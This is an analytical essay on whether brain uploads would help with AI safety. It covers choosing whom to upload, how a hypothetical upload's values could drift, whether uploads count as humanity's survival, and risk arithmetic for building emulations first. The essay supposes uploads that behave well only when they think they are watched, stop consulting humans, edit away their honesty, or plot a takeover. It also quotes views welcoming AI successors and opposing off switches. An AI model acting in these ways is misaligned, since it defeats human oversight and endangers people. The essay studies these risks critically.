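In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post written in reply, Hanson argues that a group of copies that keeps its values identical by repeatedly returning to a single version will innovate less than its rivals, because copies that have adapted to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned into one mind. He also thinks that property and contracts can achieve most of the same coordination, since a copy can agree to the terms of its life before it exists. These arguments give good reason to doubt that superorganisms would take over the economy, but they are less reassuring about a government that wants obedient police and doesn't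 mind if they innovate less.

### Whom to upload first

The choice of the first person to upload matters because every copy would share that person's weaknesses. Ordinary people have different faults and can restrain one another, but a million copies of one person might all give in to the same temptation. The first uploads might also decide who is uploaded next. Shulman suggests that it may be best to shape early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

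Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, compare choosing whom to upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". They want a volunteer aged between 21 and 65 who is compassionate, dislikes conflict, has little interest in power and has long been happy with life. They would exclude people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime, along with the research team and their families. Applicants would fill in long, deliberately tedious questionnaires. A small group would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, partly so that the researchers could see how they behaved when they weren't choosing how to present themselves on a form.

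Screening like this could rule out people with a record of cruelty or dishonesty, and a long stay would make pretending harder. But Feygin and colleagues offer no evidence that screening would predict how an upload behaves. They borrow from the selection of astronauts, but NASA could learn from how its earlier choices had performed, and there is no such record for uploads because nobody has ever had their powers. The volunteers would also be unusual, since one attraction of going first is a form of immortality, and an ambitious applicant would know which answers to give.

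Some of the criteria also conflict with the job. A passive person who avoids conflict may be less likely to seize power but also less likely to refuse an order from whoever controls the computer.

Researchers could learn more by testing a person after copying her mind than before. They could put the same saved copy through a thousand versions of a temptation, and she would remember none of the earlier ones. But Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and to be especially loyal as a result. Their good behaviour would then show only how they act when they think they are being watched. It would also be evidence only about the saved version, not about the same person after a century of experience and a dozen edits.

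Uploading several people at once would reduce dependence on any one of them. Feygin and colleagues would prefer a team of AI safety researchers, in case one emulation goes wrong. A team helps most if its members differ from each other and none can make copies without the others' consent.

### One volunteer, step by step

Suppose that Ruth, a patient and honest hospital doctor in her forties, volunteers because she wants to help make AI safe. She passes every test, and the engineers scan her brain.

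Suppose engineers copy the mind of a clinician named Ruth. The upload remembers Ruth's patients and asks after her children. If the engineers have made a small error in the rules that govern how the upload changes with experience, the first conversations won't reveal it. Perhaps frightening memories fade more slowly than they did in Ruth's brain, and after some months the upload is more suspicious than Ruth used to be. Her colleagues attribute this, perhaps correctly, to the strain of being an upload.

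The engineers then run Ruth a hundred times faster. An hour's meeting with biological colleagues now takes just over four days of her time, and if they need a day to answer a question, she waits more than three months. Hanson thinks that within a few subjective centuries, minds grow too inflexible to compete, and Ruth would reach that age in a few calendar years. She may sincerely care about people throughout, but almost all her company is now other uploads, and the long waits give her a strong practical reason to stop asking biological people before she acts.

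Suppose Ruth, a mind copied from a human, can edit herself. She is lonely, so she makes herself need company less. The change works, and she gets more done. But she had been honest partly because she cared what other people thought of her, and now she cares less. She then decides to improve her concentration, without the discomfort that might once have made her hesitate, and each version of her approves of the next.

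*Selection.* Suppose there are now a thousand copies. Ten of them have stopped pausing to raise doubts about their instructions, and each of these produces 10% more than a copy that still does. Every week the operators reassign the hardware in proportion to output, so the ratio of unquestioning copies to the others, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a tenth. The unquestioning copies are a majority after 49 weeks and more than 99% of the total after 100. The operators never decided to remove the copies that raise doubts, and may not know that this has happened.

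The last copies still remember the children and sound like Ruth, and they might never harm anyone. But Ruth was chosen for her good character, and that is no longer much evidence of what the copies will do.

A careful project could prevent much of this by running her at normal speed, forbidding edits and giving hardware to copies that raise doubts. But each precaution would make her less useful in a race against other AI, and many advocates of uploading want her help in that race.

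### A flawed human or an unknown mind

Defenders of uploading can accept all these dangers and still argue that a flawed human mind could be safer than an AI built from scratch. Few people would want to exterminate humanity even if they could, whereas such an AI might have almost any goal.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a tentative research note, gives reasons to doubt this. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, because humans fall far short of those standards and current models are more patient, honest and selfless. He adds that developers can choose training data that encourages good behaviour, while people often benefit from behaving badly. He concedes that training AI to make money could make it less nice.

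However, averages aren't enough to judge the risk of extinction, which depends on the worst cases. The online version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* includes the suggestion that human values may vary fairly little, while there is "truly massive uncertainty" about what an AI would value. In an invented example, each mind has a score for how well it would treat humanity, and any score below −3 means extinction. Human scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores have a better average of 1, but a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve, about 1 human in 740 scores below −3, compared with about 1 AI in 11.

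In the same example, the advantage could easily disappear. If faulty copying and editing made uploads vary twice as much as humans, about 1 upload in 15 would fall below the line. If the people who became uploads were also one point worse than average, about 1 in 6 would fall below it, and the AI would be safer.

The people whose minds are copied might well have worse values than average. Davidson points out that a human who takes over the world is likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. A volunteer chosen as carefully as Ruth should be better than a random human, but a billionaire who buys the first scan, or a general who orders it, may not be. An AI that takes over is probably also worse than the average AI, since the takeover suggests that attempts to align it failed.

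The flawed human is therefore the safer choice only if the upload is still psychologically human when it gains power and the way people choose it doesn't favour those who want power most. The AI must also be an unknown mind, which is less obvious if it learned from human writing and its makers have tested it at length. The case for uploading is strongest when the upload is a well-chosen, unedited person running at a modest speed, but such an upload is also the least able to compete with a superintelligence.

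## Whether uploaded or merged people would count as humanity surviving

Uploads could help humanity survive by protecting biological people, or they could be the form in which humanity survives. If Ruth's upload is only a protector, her biological neighbours' safety depends on how she behaves, not on whether she is conscious or is really Ruth. The argument from competition, however, ends with people joining the superintelligence or becoming it. If everyone did that and no biological people were left, humanity would have survived under some definitions and gone extinct under others.

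### What has to survive

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on the survival of the human species. They most want to prevent AI that changes the Earth in ways nobody can stop and leaves the species unable to survive. They ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations kept running, and leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current safety research. That seems right for research such as making AI systems easier to shut down. But anyone proposing to upload the whole population needs an answer, because it determines whether the plan would preserve humanity or cause its extinction.

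Critch and Krueger also distinguish extinction that people can't prevent from extinction that they could have prevented at every point but didn't. Their report is mainly about the unpreventable kind. If everyone freely chose to upload and nobody had any more biological children, the species would end, but not in the way they are trying to avoid.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and human agency as separate things that people could lose. It uses "AI extinction risk" only for biological extinction, and "existential AI risk" for outcomes that destroy or drastically reduce humanity's future potential. A thriving world populated only by uploads would therefore count as extinction, but perhaps not as an existential catastrophe.

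The philosopher Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* quotes several other definitions. Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent loss of its potential, so both uploads and AI built from scratch could count as survivors. Toby Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Herman Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of autonomy as a failure to survive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", which excludes uploads however well they live.

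The biological definition also highlights a practical danger. Critch and Krueger point out that people need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work in space or on Mars. A society of uploads would not itself need a habitable Earth, so any remaining biological people would depend on the uploads caring enough to keep it habitable.

### Whether an AI could be one of us

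Sauchelli asks who "us" refers to when people warn that AI may kill us all. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. "Humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings, and people care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is their own.
2. Which beings those are depends on what kind of thing each of us is.
3. If each of us is a mind, and a computer can have the right kind of mind, then some AIs could be some of us.
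4. So a future in which only AIs survive is not always our extinction.

*Animalism*, the main alternative to the view that each of us is a mind, holds that each of us is a living organism. If animalism is true, no AI without a biological body could be one of us. Sauchelli thinks many people who worry about extinction would find this too strict. He imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates and people survive by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. An animalist would have to call this extinction, even if those people later returned to biological bodies.

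Animalists could broaden their view to include other organisms suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, so that evolving into a new species wouldn't count as extinction. This version, which Sauchelli also considers, still excludes anything that isn't an organism.

The argument's first step is weaker than it looks. People often care about great-grandchildren they will never meet, so humanity's survival matters to them apart from their own survival. A theory of what each person is might therefore not settle which future beings should count as humanity.

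The third step has a larger gap, because being the same kind of thing as us doesn't make something one of us. A conscious alien would have a mind, but its survival wouldn't count as ours. An upload's memories and plans continue those of a particular person, whereas an AI built from scratch might be conscious without continuing anyone's memories or plans. Sauchelli says a good definition should include some of our descendants and exclude dangerous AIs, but he describes the necessary connection, a mixture of ancestry and shared culture, only for organisms. His argument therefore makes a better case for counting uploads than for counting other AIs.

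Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some of us would survive. If a hundred uploads outlived everybody else, humanity would not strictly be extinct, but billions of people would be dead. Sauchelli also doubts that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness, so he is sceptical that any AI, at least of the current type, could be one of us.

### Whether anyone would be there

Chalmers thinks a good enough upload would be conscious. He favours functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. He points out that we can't explain how neurons produce experience any more than we can explain how silicon could.

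In his main argument, Chalmers imagines tiny devices replacing a person's neurons one at a time. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the person behaves as before and says the same things about her experience. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or continue. If it vanished suddenly, one neuron or some smaller part would make the difference between rich experience and none, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who functions normally could be so wrong about her own mind. He concludes that her consciousness would most likely continue, even after every neuron had been replaced.

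The weak point is her own testimony, which can't count as evidence because the devices would make her say the same things either way. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can still see, though they bump into furniture, which Chalmers's imagined person wouldn't do.

Chalmers expects that meeting friends and relatives with partly replaced brains will convince most people that uploads are conscious. It probably would, but those friends and relatives would be just as convincing if uploads were not conscious. In that case, humanity could replace itself with uploads that feel nothing without anyone noticing.

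His argument also covers only exact functional copies. It offers less reassurance about uploads that contain trained substitute parts or have edited themselves.

### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers compares it to a perfect identical twin, whose survival may be some consolation if you die but doesn't mean that you survive.

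On the *psychological* view of personal identity, a person survives if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. On the *bodily* view, a person survives only if their brain or living organism does. The two views disagree most sharply about *destructive uploading*, in which scanning the brain destroys it. On the bodily view, this kills the person and creates a replacement, while on the psychological view, the person may wake up in the computer.

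Chalmers presents an argument for the pessimistic view that a person doesn't survive uploading. Suppose Dave is scanned and uploaded without being harmed, leaving both a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with the claim to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as their closest continuation, which would be DigiDave only if BioDave no longer existed. This oddly makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to someone else.

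*Gradual uploading* is the optimists' best case. If engineers replaced 1% of Dave's brain each month, it would be strange to say that he died in any particular month, and if he survived every month, he survived the whole process. But small changes can add up to a large one, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. It is also unclear why speed should matter. If Dave survives a replacement that takes eight years, he should presumably survive one that takes a day, and a very fast replacement looks much like destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but would hesitate before undergoing it.

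The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connection, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. Suppose uploading destroys Dave's brain but produces two equally good uploads. They are two people, so they can't both be Dave, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet each has everything that a single successful upload would have had, so this outcome hardly seems as bad as death. On Parfit's view, destructive uploading could be about as good as ordinary survival. But connection comes in degrees, so an upload that had changed greatly over a century would preserve less of what mattered about the original.

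Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, accepts that there may currently be no good reason to reject an account of identity based on psychological continuity, but warns that later discoveries could change this. He compares it to fatherhood. Before genetics, someone might reasonably have thought that, in some societies, being a child's father just meant taking on the role and having others accept it. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly persuade people that an emulation isn't the person whose brain it came from, but this discovery would be of little use if everyone had already uploaded.

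### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that uncertainty about whether an upload would be conscious is reason enough to refuse uploading. He borrows his doubt from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle thought computers, like the man, handle symbols without understanding them. Kurzweil thinks the person would survive with a much more powerful mind, but if Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts and destructive uploading is a form of suicide.

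Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% confident in Kurzweil's view should refuse to upload. People who refuse may still have enhancements that leave their brains intact, and perhaps very long and healthy lives, so they have more to lose than a patient dying of cancer today. But a 20% risk of death isn't enough to settle the question. If that biological life has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, uploading is better on average whenever a successful upload's life is worth more than 1.25. Agar's argument therefore works only if the benefits of uploading are fairly modest, or if people are unwilling to risk a good life for a better one.

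In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide anyone, because too many actions fall under it. This is a good reply to Agar's claim that it is irrational to upload without being certain of surviving. It works less well against his more careful claim that the probabilities matter and that the probability of dying by uploading is substantial.

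Agar also assumes that people who refuse to upload will live, which defenders of the necessity claim might deny. Suppose an upload's life were no better than a biological one but entirely safe from AI. Someone who saw a 20% chance that uploading would kill them should then upload if staying biological carried a higher risk of death.

If all of humanity uploaded, however, there would be a one in five risk, at Agar's odds, that nobody would survive, because every upload fails if Searle is right. Keeping some people biological would remove that particular risk.

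The philosopher Susan Schneider has similar worries about merging. If computer chips can't support consciousness, replacing the brain tissue that does would weaken a person's experience and eventually end it. Even if chips can support it, adding enough machinery might change someone's memory and character so much that the original person no longer existed. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't answer this second worry, because the purpose of merging is to change how a person thinks. Agar would allow people to replace parts of the brain with peripheral functions, such as processing vision, but not the parts they consider essential to conscious thought. Someone who followed his advice would be more likely to survive the merger but less able to keep up with AI.

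### Four futures

Four invented futures show that particular people, the human species and human values need not all survive together. In the *migration*, everyone gradually uploads, keeps their values and has no more biological children. In the *reserve*, an AI with no human origins breeds healthy humans in captivity and raises them to want only food and entertainment. In the *single scan*, a billion copies of one person take over the world and everyone else dies. In the *inheritance*, the last humans die peacefully and childless, and kind, curious AIs that have learned from human writing carry on humanity's art and science.

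| Future | People alive today | The species | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | Survive on the psychological view, die on the bodily view | Ends | Continue |
| Reserve | Die | Continues | Mostly lost |
| Single scan | One survives at most | Ends | Only one person's continue |
| Inheritance | Die | Ends | Continue |

If survival means only that the species continues, the reserve makes the necessity claim false, because people there survive a superintelligence with no human part. Defenders can avoid this by saying that survival also requires autonomy. But to count the migration as survival, they have to drop the biological requirement. The argument from competition therefore needs a definition on which humanity survives as free minds, with or without bodies. That definition is defensible, but most people wouldn't understand humanity's survival that way.

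Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* insists on the biological meaning, and argues that the outcome Altman considers good, in which people merge with AI, would itself be the extinction of our species. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* adds that uploads would be a new species of "digital posthumans", because they would have no bodies, never age and share memories so freely that everyone would blend into a hive mind. But uploads could refuse to share memories, and one that lived much as its original did would be closer to a person than this description suggests. Our species would still end, although on the psychological view this could happen without anyone dying.

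The Nation also predicts that the rich will reserve uploading for themselves. That would be a version of the single scan, with a few thousand people instead of one. In both cases the superintelligence would be entirely human in origin, yet almost everyone would die. Making more copies may not help either. Kent asks whether living the same life many times is worth much more than living it once. If it isn't, a billion identical copies might preserve little more of humanity than one.

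### Accepting AI successors

Some people would accept a future without copied or merged humans. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began his answer, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Someone with this view could agree that humanity will survive only if superintelligence is partly human, yet see no reason to make it partly human. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls people who welcome replacing humanity with AI "AI successionists" and argues for a new humanism to oppose them.

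In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that a descendant, in the general theory of natural selection, is something that inherits features from an earlier thing and can pass them on, with or without DNA. He regards advanced AIs as literal descendants because they are inheriting human culture, and he thinks people should indulge them as they do their children. His argument doesn't require a human mind to be copied or joined to a machine, although such AIs would still be partly human in the loosest sense, because they learned from people.

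But Hanson defines "descendant" so broadly that, he says, it technically covers novels and even a pebble knocked along by another pebble. Having descendants in this sense can't be enough for humanity to survive. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that, among other things, do the least harm to other descendants. An AI that killed people's biological children would do badly by that standard. One reader replied that people rarely value descendants as such, and care more about particular people and humanity in general.

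In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that AIs with suitable values might govern in people's interests. He compares government to rubbish collection, which machines could take over if they did it better. Biological people would survive under this arrangement, so he disagrees with the necessity claim over its premise that only a mind of human origin can be trusted to care about them. In one of his examples, the AI soldiers are all emulations of George Washington's brain, but they could equally be machines built from scratch, as long as they were loyal to democracy.

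## What strategic analysis says about building brain emulations first

Several people who have studied the matter lean towards wanting uploads to arrive before any other kind of superintelligence, but they are much less sure that anyone should try to bring this about. Uploads might greatly improve humanity's safety once they existed, but a research programme that aimed at them and failed to produce them could leave the world in more danger than before.

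### An unstable stage

Salamon divided humanity's possible situations into those that last and those that don't. Business as usual doesn't last, because new technology will eventually end it. She listed four situations that do last: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control and one that they don't. An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI designs cleverer AI. She expected emulation, like business as usual, not to last, so its value depends on whether it makes a good outcome more likely.

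Some of her reasons for expecting it to help are unrelated to the values that uploads would copy. Developers who fear losing a race are tempted to skip safety work. Governments and companies could also prepare for uploads much more easily than for an AI whose design nobody knows, because uploads would be similar to people. For example, governments could write laws about copying before anyone could scan a brain.

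Salamon also suggested that uploads might take a longer view than biological people, because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change in technology, which might make them take the next one seriously. This is only a guess, and people who have come through one predicted catastrophe unharmed sometimes become complacent about the next.

### Turning four years into four thousand

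Salamon's sum, in which a four-year lead at a thousand times human speed becomes 4,000 years of safety research, is correct, but it assumes all of the following:

1. The four years are a lead over every route to superintelligence, not just over other emulation projects.
2. Nobody steals the uploads or the knowledge of how to make them.
3. The leader has enough hardware to run a useful number of researchers at a thousand times human speed, from the start.
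4. The research consists almost entirely of thinking.
5. The researchers stay sane, cooperative and mentally flexible for as long as the work takes.
6. They spend the time on safety, and whoever controls the computers lets them.
7. Enough working time will solve the problem.

This result depends on how fast the emulations run. At five times human speed, the same lead gives only 20 subjective years. How fast they could run depends mainly on how much hardware each one needs.

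In her example of the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union caught up with help from spies. An upload is a file, so a thief could steal the uploaded researchers as well as their notes. A rival could also build superintelligence without uploads. If one company leads in brain scanning by four years, but another is six months from building superintelligence by a different method, the first company has only six months to use its lead.

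Whether the work is mostly thinking matters even more. Suppose 1% of a project is waiting for things that uploads can't speed up, such as a delivery of chips or an experiment on a large AI system. In four years, the uploads would then do about 364 years' worth of ordinary work instead of 4,000. If waiting makes up 10% of the project, they would do about 40 years' worth.

Salamon counted one version of this delay as an advantage. She cited Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every 18 months. Faster computers make dangerous projects easier, but uploads would speed up along with the computers they run on. From an upload's point of view, hardware would stop improving, so uploads could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing. The tests would also seem painfully slow to them. If training an AI system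 takes 30 days, uploaded researchers running at a thousand times human speed would wait 82 subjective years for the result.

The value of those 82 years therefore depends on what kind of work alignment research requires. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom hoped for mathematical theorems about how an AI would behave as it became more intelligent. Uploads could make a lot of progress on theorems in that time, but they would make much less if the only way to learn what an AI will do is to train it and observe it.

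The emulated researchers also wouldn't necessarily work on safety. The same team could design a superintelligence a thousand times faster than biological researchers could, or weapons for the government that owned the hardware. And if minds become inflexible after a few centuries, as Hanson expects, the project would have to keep replacing its researchers with fresh copies who knew only what their predecessors had written down.

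Four thousand years is best treated as an upper limit. But the argument would still matter if the real figure were only 1% of that, because 40 extra years is longer than alignment research has existed as a field.

### A second dangerous transition

Bostrom's main objection to building emulations first is that humanity would still face the danger from AI later. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, explains that humanity might have to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI more powerful than they are. If the more powerful AI came first, humanity would have to survive only that transition. A well-behaved superintelligence could then presumably manage the arrival of emulations.

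To combine the two risks, multiply the chances of surviving each transition and subtract the result from one:

total risk = 1 − (1 − emulation risk) × (1 − later AI risk)

Here, "later AI risk" means the AI risk that remains after a world has survived the arrival of uploads. The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Order of events | Emulation risk | Risk from other AI | Total risk |
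|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | None | 30% | 30% |
| Uploads first, and they help a lot | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Uploads first, and they help a little | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Uploads first, break-even | 10% | About 22% | 30% |

If uploads make the later AI only slightly safer, building them first still leaves the world worse off, because they add a risk of their own. If that added risk is 10%, uploads must cut the later risk from 30% to below about 22% to lower the total risk.

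The result depends heavily on how risky AI would be if it were built first. If that risk is 90% and emulation carries a 10% risk of its own, the uploads need only reduce the AI risk to just under 89% to justify building them first. If the risk from building AI first is only 5%, no amount of help from the uploads could justify emulation's 10% risk. This is why *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about people's ability to control AI among the conditions that favour promoting emulation.

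According to the necessity claim, AI without human origins is almost certain to be fatal. If the risk from this later AI is 100%, the total risk is also 100%, however safe the uploads are. So for someone who accepts the claim, uploads are useful only if they ensure that nobody ever builds such AI. Salamon's plan, in which uploads build the later AI carefully, makes no sense on this view. If emulation carries a 10% risk and there is a 20% chance that somebody builds the later AI anyway, the total risk is 28%.

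Uploads might make the second transition, from emulations to AI, safer for several reasons. According to *Superintelligence 27*, this transition should be less explosive because the world would already have many fast minds. Supervisors who are closer to an AI in ability should also find it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might extend its lead and develop AI with little interference.

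The first transition is harder to assess. Some people expect emulation to arrive more gradually than other AI, which would give everyone longer to respond. Bostrom was unsure of this, and pointed out that a slower transition also makes it more likely that several rival powers get the technology, which he considered dangerous. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk from both transitions is unclear.

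The formula can also obscure a connection between the two risks. Uploads could add helpful researchers, but a world that survives their arrival might also have a harsher economy or be close to war. The later AI risk could then be higher than the original 30%.

### Eth's three paths

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that a second transition would probably follow but argues that uploads should still come first. He compares AI that programmers design from the ground up, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation, and uses a J-shaped curve to describe how safe each is likely to be.

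The curve combines two effects. The more an AI resembles a brain, the messier it is, and the harder it is for engineers to give it the values they choose. But an AI that resembles a brain very closely already has human values. AI designed from the ground up gets some benefit from being tidy, and uploads get a larger one from being human. Neuromorphic AI gets neither, so it is at the bottom of the J.

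Eth drew the curve from judgement, not data. Its single scale of resemblance to the brain also has no obvious place for a language model, which is nothing like a brain scan but learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Eth argues against AI designed from the ground up partly because programmers would find it hard to specify values such as fairness and happiness. That is less of a problem if a system can learn a working idea of fairness from human writing, though understanding fairness is different from caring about it.

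Eth thinks the arrival of uploads would be fairly safe. The world already has billions of minds with human-level intelligence, and none has taken over. The brain is also so messy and interconnected that an upload would struggle to improve itself quickly, which would give people time to stop a dangerous one. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about recognising antisocial people, while nobody has comparable experience with AI designed from the ground up.

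The reassurance about takeovers is hard to reconcile with the argument about lead time. None of those billions of people could copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than everybody else. Uploads fast enough to do thousands of years of research before a rival catches up could also spend thousands of years plotting a takeover. Slow uploads would be easier to stop but much less help with the second transition.

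He is more persuasive about how uploads could make later AI safer. People produce a limited amount of behaviour and comments each year for an AI to learn human values from, and fast uploads could produce far more. Uploads would also make merging with AI more practical, because engineers could connect an AI to a simulated brain without surgery, and the upload might think quickly enough to keep up.

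Eth hopes that people would choose to upload those they considered more ethical than themselves. A well-coordinated group from many cultures might then approach what Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Eth admits that market forces could overwhelm this selection. He adopts Hanson's prediction that competition would favour patient, law-abiding uploads who prepare for disasters, traits that seem ideal for safety research. But the same competition might lead companies to treat safeguards as optional.

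Eth argues that if a team of the best uploads can't build safe AI, biological people are even less likely to. This is probably true, and it is a reason to prefer uploads for the job, but it doesn't show that the job is possible or that anyone should attempt it.

### Living among digital people

Uploads might reduce the danger from AI even if none of them worked on alignment. Someone has to check what an AI does, and a biological supervisor who takes a minute over each decision slows a fast AI so much that its owner will want to remove her. An upload could check decisions at closer to the AI's own pace. Uploads would also narrow the gap in power between the AI and everyone else, and companies that could hire them might have less reason to develop AI.

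Uploads could easily lead companies to spend more on AI, not less. Uploads need rest and would presumably have rights, so an employer might still prefer an AI that needs neither. A population of uploads would also make the economy grow faster and increase the demand for computers. If the economy doubled while the share of it spent on AI fell by a third, spending on AI would still rise by a third.

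A society of uploads would have strong reasons to police its computers, since anyone who stole a copy of a person could enslave or torture her on a private server. Those precautions would also make it harder for a rogue AI to find somewhere to run. If they failed, the result would be a new kind of cruelty on a large scale as well as a security problem.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger of emulation depends strongly on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. A government that could seize a rival's data centres could use them to run millions of its own emulated workers and soldiers, so each side would have a reason to strike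 first.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open research would make emulation safer if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards thinking security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software.

They also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This conflicts with the argument about lead time, which relies on very fast uploads having longer to prepare for AI. It is hard to have both that preparation and a gradual arrival that lets society adjust, so a strategist has to decide whether the transition to uploads or the transition to AI is more dangerous. Each year of progress in chips also weakens the case for hurrying, because the slow processors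 that would have made the change gradual are already out of date.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This would presumably make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

### Research that helps other developers

The research needed to create uploads might not be safe, even if a world with them would be. Bostrom thought attempts at whole brain emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted human mind. He disliked neuromorphic AI because its makers could succeed without understanding what they had built. In The Conversation, he compared them to a student who passes an exam by copying a classmate's work.

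Emulation research might do harm until it has nearly succeeded, because AI developers can use partial results. An emulation project has to reproduce everything that makes a person who she is, including whatever makes her kind, but an AI developer can take just the parts that make brains good at learning and supply the rest by other means. Long before anyone could emulate a whole person, researchers would have partial brain emulations, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron changes with experience, and the tools for making more. AI developers could use these straight away, while the benefit to safety would come only at the end.

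This strengthens the small-chance objection. A failed long shot usually wastes only effort, but a failed emulation project may also have helped somebody else build dangerous AI. To use invented numbers again, suppose the risk is 30% if nobody attempts emulation, 23.5% if uploads arrive first, and 33% if an attempt fails. A project with a 10% chance of success would then increase the overall risk to about 32%. It would need nearly a one in three chance of success to be worth starting. But if failure raised the risk only to 30.1%, a chance of about 1.5% would be enough.

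Secrecy might limit the damage, but it would be hard to maintain in a large project lasting many years. Staff who left would take their knowledge with them, including the fact that a method works. Open research would reveal everything at once, so Eckersley and Sandberg's advice to publish looks much worse if spillover is the main danger. Researchers also could not easily avoid understanding the brain they were copying, since they would need working models of its parts to know whether they had recorded the right things.

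Salamon also recognized that the three things emulation requires (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) all bring brain-like AI closer. In her talk, she was most uncertain about whether people could make emulation come first, and she concluded only that speeding it up was worth investigating.

Advocates of emulation sometimes argue for spillover themselves. Carboncopies argues that the present approach to AI may stall, that further progress may then depend on insights from the human brain, and that people who want to hedge against this should work on emulation now. If that is right, emulation research could restart AI development.

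### Wiring maps and learning rules

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that some of this research is much safer than the rest. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he distinguishes the brain's general learning algorithms from its innate drives. The learning algorithms run in the cortex and several other regions, and he thinks anyone who understood them could soon build superhuman AI. The drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and they include the social instincts that he believes underlie friendship and morality. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, so that they know how to make an AI compassionate before they know how to make it powerful.

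Connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, should help with that order. In the cortex, a wiring map mostly records what a particular brain has learned and gives only indirect evidence about how it learned. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would greatly help researchers work out what each one does. Byrnes thinks neuroscience is currently working in the wrong order, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions.

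Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also argue for mapping the deep brain structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think these circuits could give clues about how to design rewards that lead AI systems to behave well. They worry that training chatbots on people's ratings changes a system's outward behaviour but not its internal drives.

These arguments support brain research that helps align other AI, which is a different project from making uploads. If engineers could use knowledge of human social instincts to build a compassionate machine from scratch, the necessity claim would be false. Byrnes also thinks better brain maps could make it possible for emulation to come first, which he had previously doubted. If researchers already had complete maps of human brains when somebody discovered how the cortex learns, they might be able to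 make uploads at almost the same time as others made brain-like AI. With secrecy and luck, uploads might exist for a year or two before brain-like AI does.

He also cautions that a wiring map leaves out chemistry that an emulation may need, so uploads could still take years longer than brain-like AI. He adds that if researchers understood the learning regions but not the drives, they might produce an emulation as clever as the original person but without the instincts that made that person safe.

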